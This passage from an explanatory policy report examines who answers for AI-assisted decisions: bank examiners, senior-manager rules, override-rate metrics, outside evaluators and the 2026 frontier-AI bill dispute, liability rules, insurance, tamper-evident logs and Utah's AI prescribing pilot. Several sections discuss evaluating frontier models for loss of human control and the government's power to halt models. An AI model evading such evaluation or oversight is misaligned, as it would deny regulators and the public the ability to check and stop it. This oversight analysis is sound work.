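The OCC has since addressed part of the omission. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, the risk of the lender's agent would depend more on its power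 to freeze accounts than on how advanced it is.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework includes sections on human oversight and independent challenge but does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and "a human", whom the footnote does not name, reviewed, edited and approved it.

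Examiners can still question banks about AI. Regulators had begun to raise it in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). People disagree more about what an examiner can do after a bad answer. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

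### Naming a senior person

The UK's Senior Managers Regime fills a gap in effective challenge by settling who answers if the challenge fails or never happens. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when an inquiry found that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, including consumer lenders. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

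A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Suppose the lender is British and its wrongful freezes break the rules on treating customers fairly. Like the reviewer, the executive in charge of collections can't tell which of today's freezes are wrong. But she can ask how long a proper review takes, and she can work out that 300 reviews in an eight-hour day leave 96 seconds for each. Reasonable steps would probably include finding out how many errors the reviewer catches, hiring more staff or limiting what the agent may propose. Her accountability gap is much smaller than the reviewer's, because she answers for an arrangement she can evaluate and change.

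A case about ordinary software shows how the test might apply to a system bought from a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that uses the same "reasonable steps" standard. He had not ensured that TSB got enough assurance of its main IT supplier's readiness. By analogy, an executive who accepts a vendor's word that its agent is accurate may not have done enough.

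It is less clear how much assurance would be enough for AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan special rules for AI, because existing rules, including this regime, already apply. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm.

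Such guidance would help an executive who wants to do the job properly, but other executives could treat it as a list of documents to collect. Regulators have rarely penalised individual senior managers, so the threat of a penalty may affect what executives write down more than how many reviewers they hire.

### Why an override rate misleads

An organisation that has to prove its reviewers are checking needs a way to measure their checking. Caputo proposes that government agencies audit a random sample of their officials' responses to AI recommendations, and look for approvals that come too fast for anyone to have checked. Agencies would also monitor override rates, the share of recommendations each official rejects. An official who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, is probably not exercising judgement. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would have to give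 written reasons even when they agree with the AI.

Requiring reasons for agreement removes the bias that arises when only an override needs a report. But if the loan reviewer spent three minutes explaining each of the day's 300 decisions, the explanations would take 15 hours. A reviewer could also ask a language model to write the reasons, which would then prove very little.

Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer would have an override rate of 1%, and so would a reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 1% of proposals at random.

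| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 100 | About 1 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | About 99 |
| Good proposals blocked | 0 | About 99 |
| Caught, out of 20 planted errors | 20 | Usually none |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, though one stops every error and the other blocks about 99 good proposals for each error it stops. If a share *p* of proposals are wrong, and a reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the good ones, the override rate is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Many combinations of *d* and *f* give the same rate, so it is impossible to work out either from the rate alone.

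Planted errors measure *d* directly. Even three would almost certainly distinguish these two reviewers, because the random one would catch all three only about once in a million attempts. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 30% of errors from one who catches 40% takes far more planted errors.

Planted errors can also mislead a lender that uses no other measure, because a reviewer who rejects every proposal would catch them all. The override rate helps here, because a reviewer who rejects only 1% of real proposals can't be blocking many good ones. A reviewer who catches nearly all the planted errors and has a low override rate is probably doing well, at least on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

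An organisation should not set a target for overrides. Green reports that several guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Under a strict version of that rule, the random reviewer could pass and an excellent reviewer of a very accurate agent could fail. Green adds that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

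This also affects Caputo's larger proposal. He wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system that covers its purpose, tests, changes and monitoring, including whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if someone independent had verified that the agency met defined audit standards. People affected could still challenge specific flaws. The presumption would reward agencies for testing their systems, but if the standards accepted an override rate as proof of human review, an agency could qualify for the presumption with the random reviewer.

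### Answering for the limits set in advance

Some AI agents act so often that nobody could approve each action without defeating the point of using them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight of such agents must begin before they act. The person who deploys the agent, called the principal, sets out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter to a human. Afterwards the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

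Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would have rejected this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must answer to the students, even if her instructions were reasonable and she could not have foreseen the problem. They call this strict moral answerability. It is strict because, like liability for some offences, it doesn't depend on fault. She owes them an explanation and a justification, or an excuse. She deserves blame only if she was careless in setting the instructions or inspecting the results. Their account leaves open who must pay compensation.

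Baum and colleagues argue that a leader who may have had no chance to stop a particular refusal still had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. This is their reply to the objection that nobody should have to answer for something they had no chance to prevent. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions because of its design, its provider must answer. The leader and the provider may both have to answer in full for the same harm, since one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's.

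Making the lender answer is fairer than questioning the reviewer about each freeze, because the reviewer did not write the agent's instructions or decide that it could propose freezes. Whoever did should be able to tell a borrower why the agent had that role, what limits it worked under and how the lender tested them. The borrower is entitled to this explanation even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent picked her account.

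Luck still matters, because two managers could set identical limits and test them equally well, and only one might have to face an angry borrower after a freak error. That seems acceptable if she owes only an honest explanation, but much less so if her employer treats the need to explain as a mark against her. Yet if no consequences can follow, by Bovens's definition she is only supplying information, and nobody is accountable. One solution is to penalise only careless managers and have the lender compensate borrowers whether or not anyone was careless.

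Strict answerability would also be unfair to a manager who had no real choice about the limits. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may constrain a principal, and say their account does not yet cover principals that are institutions. At a lender, one manager may have copied the agent's limits from the vendor's default settings, while another set the quota and a director approved the budget, so each could explain only part of the arrangement. A senior manager with formal responsibility for all of it could reasonably owe the borrower a full answer, provided she had the power to change the limits or refuse to deploy the agent.

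## The case for outside evaluators and for shifting liability

A senior manager who is accountable for the lender's agent still has to find out whether it works, but a small lender may have no staff who can test it. She could use an outside evaluator, such as an auditor, test body or public institute, that is independent of both the lender and the developer. An evaluator can also save lenders from repeating the same test. If 50 lenders use the same agent and each checks 1,000 old accounts at ten minutes per account, they spend about 8,300 hours in total. One evaluator could do the work once, in 167 hours, and give all 50 lenders the results.

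Lenders would learn little from the shared results about what differs between them. A lender whose reviewer has 96 seconds per file, for example, would still have to measure how many errors that reviewer catches.

Outside evaluators also help only if someone has a reason to hire them and act on their findings. A lender that loses $20 from an error that costs the borrower $400 has little reason to do either. The case for evaluators is therefore often paired with a proposal to make whoever could prevent an error at the lowest cost liable for it.

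### Who hires the evaluator

In an ordinary private audit, the developer or deployer chooses and pays the auditing firm, and the two agree on what the firm may see. This is quick to set up, but the client can replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to reduce that temptation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of wrongful freezes, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete on price and method, while the government checks their results and can take away their licences.

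The threat of losing its licence is important because it can give an evaluator a financial reason to report serious flaws. Suppose an evaluator would lose a $2 million client by reporting one. If the government re-examines one in ten of its reports, always finds a hidden flaw when it does, and would then revoke a licence worth $30 million in future fees, hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the client is worth. An evaluator without a licence risks only its reputation, and some clients may prefer an evaluator known for leniency.

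California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was built on similar ideas. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and the original version gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Fathom, a non-profit that supported it, has promoted the same model in other states under the name "independent verification organisations".

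Public institutes don't depend on clients for money. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, but it relies largely on developers for access and can't stop them from releasing a model.

Bank supervisors have much more power. Government examiners work inside large banks with access to systems and staff. They can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management, and in extreme cases they can close it. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, described these powers to CNBC, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the story in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026).

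### The 2026 dispute over frontier AI

Developers, legislators and safety advocates spent much of 2026 arguing over which of these designs should apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators of these models look mainly for catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control, so the loan reviewer could not use a clean report to identify which freezes are wrong. But a scheme for lending or medicine would also have to settle who hires evaluators and who can ignore them.

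In June, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for describing preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the institutions that would assess the models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted mandatory testing for risks including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

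In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

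In October six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, joined them. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Anthropic's criteria, which include expertise and independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

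Accenture probably meets the financial criterion. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would add only about 0.3% a year to its revenue. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason to want the models to look safe. A small non-profit has no such business to protect, but it could much more easily become dependent on a single client.

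#### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but would let those evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that would require evaluators to meet standards and hold licences. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors under Anthropic's version would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

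According to Hashim, the draft also doesn't let the Commerce Department, the agency in charge, set standards for evaluators. This contradicts Anthropic's own June proposal, which asked governments to set such standards. The draft leaves out the licence that Hadfield and Clark's market depends on.

The other main dispute was about how to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

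Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wants the government to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He adds that the evaluator a lab picks may be the government's only source of information from inside that lab.

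Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, since a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. But a short block that expires unless a court upholds it would limit the damage from a wrong decision. A court that starts out trusting neither the agency nor the evaluator may take too long to understand the evidence. Judges are approvers too, and few could evaluate a dispute about a frontier model without relying on someone else's expertise.

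Critics also objected that the draft would preempt California's SB 53 and similar state laws on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so the loss would extend beyond California. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness to some extent. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Act's June forerunner proposed preempting state laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

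Anthropic promised to revise its draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the new language would make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Hashim acknowledges that the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz still doubted that the draft was clearly better than no bill, given the state laws it would remove.

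#### The November plan

Amodei's next proposal was much stronger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the details. Government agencies or third parties they license would test models. The government could block training runs inside a company as well as releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm.

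This would meet most of the objections to the October draft. Parekh thinks that the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, comes close to a licence to train. It would give the government far more power than OpenAI's leaders had in mind in the essay they published the same day, which mentions no government role.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. In September, some critics had already accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety fears to promote rules that would protect them from competition and liability. Hill's point about cost supports the accusation about competition, because continuous supervision is expensive and large companies can more easily afford it. Complying with the plan would not shield companies from liability, which counts against the other part of the accusation.

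The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets its standards | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary scheme | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least for Accenture | Nobody yet | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's October draft | The developer | The developer | Evaluators certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Amodei's November plan | A government agency tests, or licenses others to | Not settled | Government | Government |
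| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Government | Depends on the powers in the licence |
| Public institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Usually the developer |
| Bank supervision | Government | Banks, through fees | Government | The supervisor |

### What access is worth without power

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models for several developers, told CNBC that evaluators "have no veto". They can force a developer to make an informed decision by finding and recording risks it missed, but the developer still decides. He said that questioning a model from outside can show whether it can do something dangerous, but that to judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may need access to its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and logs. Even then, a serious risk may appear only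 in a combination of conditions that nobody tried.

Hill doubts that access alone is enough. She thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Apollo Research, which does such work, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

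Evaluators who can publish their findings have some influence even without a veto. If METR reported that Anthropic had ignored a serious risk, Anthropic would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and legislators. Bovens would call these groups forums, though only some of them can impose significant consequences. A lender's evaluator would need a similar right to publish, or at least to report to the lending regulator, because almost nobody would notice if the lender withheld a bad report.

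Public money doesn't prevent capture, which happens when overseers come to serve those they oversee. The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly raised concerns that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does not require case managers on its bank supervision teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Hill added that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures, and that critics often accuse them afterwards of being too close to the banks.

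Supporters can reply that the risk of capture depends partly on how evaluators are paid and chosen. Companies could pay into a common fund, an agency could assign evaluators at random, and the evaluators could rotate every few years. Companies would then be unable to reward evaluators for favourable reports, though this wouldn't guarantee that the evaluators were competent. The October draft had none of these protections, so capture is a much stronger objection to that draft than to outside evaluation in general.

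### Who can prevent an error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the argument for shifting liability in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to hold liable the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

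Suppose 100 hospitals use an AI system that reads scans and drafts reports, which a radiologist signs. Each hospital handles 20,000 scans a year. An error harms a patient in one of every 1,000 scans, at an average cost of $50,000 per harm, so 20 patients are harmed per hospital each year and 2,000 in total. Any one of three precautions would prevent the same half of these harms, so combining them would prevent no more.

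| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost for all 100 hospitals | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Spends three more minutes on every scan, at $150 an hour | $15 million | $15,000 |
| Hospital | Finds out which kinds of scan the system misreads and sends those to a second reader | $6 million | $6,000 |
| Developer | Collects better data and corrects the model | $4 million | $4,000 |

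Every precaution costs less than the $50,000 harm it prevents, but taking more than one would be wasteful because they all prevent the same harms. If the law makes the radiologists pay for the harms, they may take the $15 million precaution, or they may not because the hospital won't give them the time. If the law makes the developer pay, the developer has a reason to spend $4 million on a precaution to avoid $50 million in compensation.

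The developer can prevent these harms most cheaply here only because one fix covers every hospital. If five hospitals used the system, the same $4 million would prevent 50 harms, at $80,000 per harm, which is more than each harm costs. The hospitals could still prevent them for $6,000 per harm. In this example, prevention costs less at the hospitals whenever fewer than 67 of them use the system. It probably also costs less there when the error has a local cause, such as a new scanner that the developer doesn't know about.

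Contracts could in theory correct a bad liability rule. If the hospitals had to pay, they could jointly offer the developer $4 million for a better model and save $2 million compared with acting alone. In practice, 100 hospitals may struggle to agree, and a large developer can offer them all the same licence terms. Patients, who bear any uncompensated harm, take no part in the negotiation.

Calabresi's argument rarely supports holding the approver liable. A loan reviewer or radiologist sees one case at a time, can't change the system and often can't change the workload. The exception is an error that the approver can easily recognise, such as an invented citation in a lawyer's brief.

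### When the developer can't foresee the use

A developer can object that it doesn't control what others build with its model. It may have sold a general-purpose model to a vendor that turned it into an agent, and a lender may then have told the agent to freeze accounts. Making the developer pay for every wrongful freeze would raise prices for careful customers and might lead it to ban the use of its model in lending.

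Each party can be held liable for what it controls. A developer could answer for flaws in the model and for uses it could reasonably expect, the vendor for the agent's design, and the lender for its quota. Courts would sometimes struggle to divide responsibility, but this approach would give each party a reason to tell the others what it knows. A developer that had to pay for foreseeable misuse would want to warn lenders about it, and a lender that ignored the warning would find it harder to blame the developer.

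### What EU law now covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts part of this into law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It could help a patient harmed by a misread scan, but it won't help a borrower whose only loss is financial.

The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

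If a defect in the AI system and a radiologist's mistake together caused the injury, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer therefore can't escape the patient's claim by pointing to the radiologist's signature on the report, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

Under the directive, courts also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A developer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove that defence. The developer remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control.

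But a wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A system that misreads one scan in 1,000 may be safer than most radiologists, and a court could decide that nobody was entitled to expect better. The developer would then owe nothing for those errors and have less reason to spend the $4 million than in the example.

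A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 as the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue when someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it later did so. National fault rules therefore still govern many claims against deployers.

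The proposal's withdrawal may matter less to AI-assisted approvals than it seems. An explanatory passage excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The drafters reasoned that victims could trace the harm to that person as easily as in a case without AI. The proposal might therefore not have helped a patient whose radiologist signed an AI-drafted report, unless a court decided that signing after a few seconds did not count as assessing it.

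### Insurers and their exclusions

Insurance could make liability lead to inspections. An insurer that would have to pay for misread scans may demand tests and charge careless hospitals more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, has combined insurance for AI agents with a standard and audits. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

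Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A hospital whose policy has such an exclusion may have to pay a claim itself. If the radiologist's malpractice policy has none, the patient's lawyer also has a reason to sue the radiologist, which would move the cost back towards the person who signed.

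Insurers have good reason to worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and would face more than four claims in a year only about once in 300 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected annual cost is the same, but it comes as a $1 billion loss about once a century. The insurer may be unable to pay that, and a small developer certainly would be. A company can't lose more than it has, so liability beyond that amount gives it little further incentive to prevent failures.

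### If a certificate becomes a shield

The original version of SB 813 shows how the two proposals can work against each other. A developer that could use a certificate to defeat a lawsuit would want to get one as cheaply as possible, and would have less reason to fix problems the certifier missed. An injured patient might get nothing, because an evaluator had approved the system for its average performance and the patient could not challenge that approval.

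The case for shielding developers from liability is strongest when certification is voluntary, because developers may not let evaluators in, or pay them, unless they get something in return. But lawmakers can offer them less than immunity. A court could treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that the patient may rebut, much like the presumption Caputo proposes for audited government systems. If certification is compulsory, as testing would be under Amodei's plan, developers need no such incentive. Amodei rejects giving immunity in exchange for compliance, which is consistent with this.

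The Product Liability Directive handles this sensibly. Courts presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so a failed test helps the patient. The patient can still pursue the case if the product passed, because compliance doesn't automatically protect the manufacturer.

### The records outsiders need

Evaluators or courts examining a wrongful freeze need to know what information the agent received, which model version and instructions it used, and what it did. They also need to know what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer spent looking at it, and what the reviewer decided. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because the companies that keep them have a reason to change them, and courts may have no way to tell whether entries are missing.

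*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that would make such records hard to dispute. It is designed for groups of AI agents and robots whose operators, vendors and insurers might blame one another. Each agent or human supervisor signs every message cryptographically, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect the message should have. At fixed intervals the system publishes a short code computed from all the messages. If anyone later alters or deletes a message, the code no longer matches.

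When something goes wrong, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages, *X*, that would have had to be different to prevent the harm. Sometimes this requires holding a second set of messages, *W*, as they were. The degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where the bars mean the number of messages in each set. Where possible, the system runs the events again without the suspected cause to check that the harm disappears.

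In the lender's case, a freeze happens only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer approves it. Removing either message would have prevented the freeze, so *X* contains one message, *W* is empty, and the agent and the reviewer each score 1. If two agents had independently ordered the freeze, removing one order would not have prevented it. *X* would contain both orders, and each agent would score 1/2. The scores are degrees of causal involvement and need not add up to one, so a court could not use them to split the compensation.

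Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, and finds someone culpable only if they broke a registered duty and the breach mattered. This protects a reviewer who follows the rules, but it gives great power to whoever writes them. If the lender registers a duty to check every proposal fully, a reviewer who signs 300 proposals a day, after 96 seconds on each, breaks that duty every time.

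Du and Chen also describe the method's practical limits. Exact replay requires fixed versions of every component, so a lender that rents a model over the internet would get only statistical evidence. The method also depends on nobody stealing a signing key, and it can't detect influence outside the recorded messages.

Earlier automated methods did badly at this task. On one benchmark, the best named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Du and Chen report that Audita cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third in groups of language models solving maths problems. On their own benchmark of incidents modelled on robot accidents, it recovered the planted responsibility exactly. These tests are quite different from a case at a bank, where people might disagree about whether the freeze was wrong at all.

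Records cannot show influence that nobody recorded, and this limit would matter most at the lender. If the manager set the quota of 300 in a meeting, the record would contain the agent's proposal and the reviewer's signature but nothing from the manager. An auditor could replay the freeze perfectly and still miss the quota that made it likely. A regulator that wanted records to show such influence would have to require lenders to log quotas, staffing decisions and changes to instructions, along with the name of the person who made each one.

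## The case for delegating only what can be checked

If the lender can't work out six months later why its agent froze an account, it could start keeping better records and, until it has them, stop letting the agent propose freezes. Restricting the agent in this way follows from the view that an organisation should give an AI system no more authority than the organisation can verify. This approach reduces the amount of work that needs checking, rather than adding more checking by equipping the reviewer or hiring an auditor.

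### Authority and evidence

Han (2026) develops this view for financial firms in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*. A firm can let an agent assist staff, recommend a decision, act once someone approves, or act alone. An agent that only summarises a loan file leaves the decision to a person. If the same agent can refuse the loan, the firm must be able to show an examiner, perhaps months later, how the refusal came about.

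Han looks for two kinds of evidence. Explainability requires a faithful link from the decision back to the inputs and rules that produced it, and a plausible story written afterwards doesn't count. Reproducibility requires the firm to be able to reconstruct the process, using the data, model version and settings of the time. For any one decision, the verifiability gap is

G = max(0, ρ − V),

where ρ is the verification that the agent's authority calls for and V is the verification that the firm's saved evidence allows. Both depend on the audience, since a log that satisfies an examiner may mean nothing to a borrower. Han also shows how to express the gap in bits, the unit of information, but acknowledges that a firm could close it on paper by storing plenty of irrelevant data.

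The lender could close the gap by saving the agent's intermediate steps, keeping a copy of the exact model, or giving the agent less to do. If another company hosts the model and won't release a copy, the lender has to run its own model or delegate less.

Han defines a firm's "authority ceiling" as the most authority it can defend. He predicts that as agents become more capable, the autonomy firms grant them will level off at this ceiling, and at a lower level where the stakes are higher. The Cigna case gives some reason to doubt this, because the insurer's doctors signed denials at 1.2 seconds each and it had already gone well past what it could verify. Firms will probably stop at the ceiling only if exceeding it harms them. The ceiling is more convincing as a rule about what firms should do than as a prediction.

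Staying under the ceiling reduces speed, flexibility and scope, a loss Han calls the "verifiability tax". Suppose the lender caps its agent at 48 freezes a day, the number one reviewer can check properly, and sends the other 252 borrowers a reminder instead. Over a year, 63,000 accounts would get a reminder in place of a freeze or a transfer to collection. If each substitution cost the lender more than about $3, hiring six more reviewers at $30,000 a year each and lifting the cap would save money.

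### What Han measured

Han has not tested the authority ceiling or the verifiability tax. He proposes that other researchers test them in real firms, for example by checking whether risk committees grant more autonomy to more capable systems when the evidence stays the same. His four studies are about reproducibility and don't measure explainability.

The clearest example uses an ordinary credit-scoring model, not a language model. Han trained one version on 5,808 records and a refreshed version on 7,745, then ran both on 1,937 other applications. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they reached different decisions on 23 applications. In one case, the old version gave a risk score of 0.558 and refused the loan, while the new version gave 0.549, just under the cutoff of 0.55, and referred the case to a person. A lender that kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal,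 and any explanation it generated would describe a referral instead. Keeping the old version as well solved both problems.

A lender that rents its model may not have that option. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release's usual answer matched the first's in every case, but agreement then fell to 29 cases. All the changed answers were more cautious. They may have been better, but a firm that had acted on the old answers could not reproduce them.

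Reproducibility proves little by itself. Han set up a small language model to answer as predictably as possible and gave it 32 real credit applications. It produced identical records every time and approved all 32, including 12 that the older scoring model had refused.

These samples are small, and most of the language models were far weaker than the best available. The studies show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Han's definition of verification is also narrow. A lender with perfect records could prove exactly how its agent came to freeze the wrong account, and its verifiability gap would be zero. To decide how much authority to give the agent, the lender also needs to know how often the agent is wrong.

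### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing AI prescribing in stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It treats adults with mild or moderate acne and refers severe cases to a clinician.

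Doctors review less as the pilot goes on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general description of such pilots, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some respects than press accounts of Nolla's plan.

| Stage | Press accounts of Nolla's pilot | The state's description |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | Two doctors independently approve each one |
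| Up to about the 500th | The system issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards, every day | Doctors review afterwards, every week, once they have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no mandatory stop |
| After that | Doctors check a sample every week | Doctors check at least 10% every month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

The accounts also differ on whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500, as Nolla's medical adviser suggests in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The arithmetic changes little either way.

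If the doctors find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule described earlier. After 500 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%, which still allows up to six dangerous prescriptions in every 1,000.

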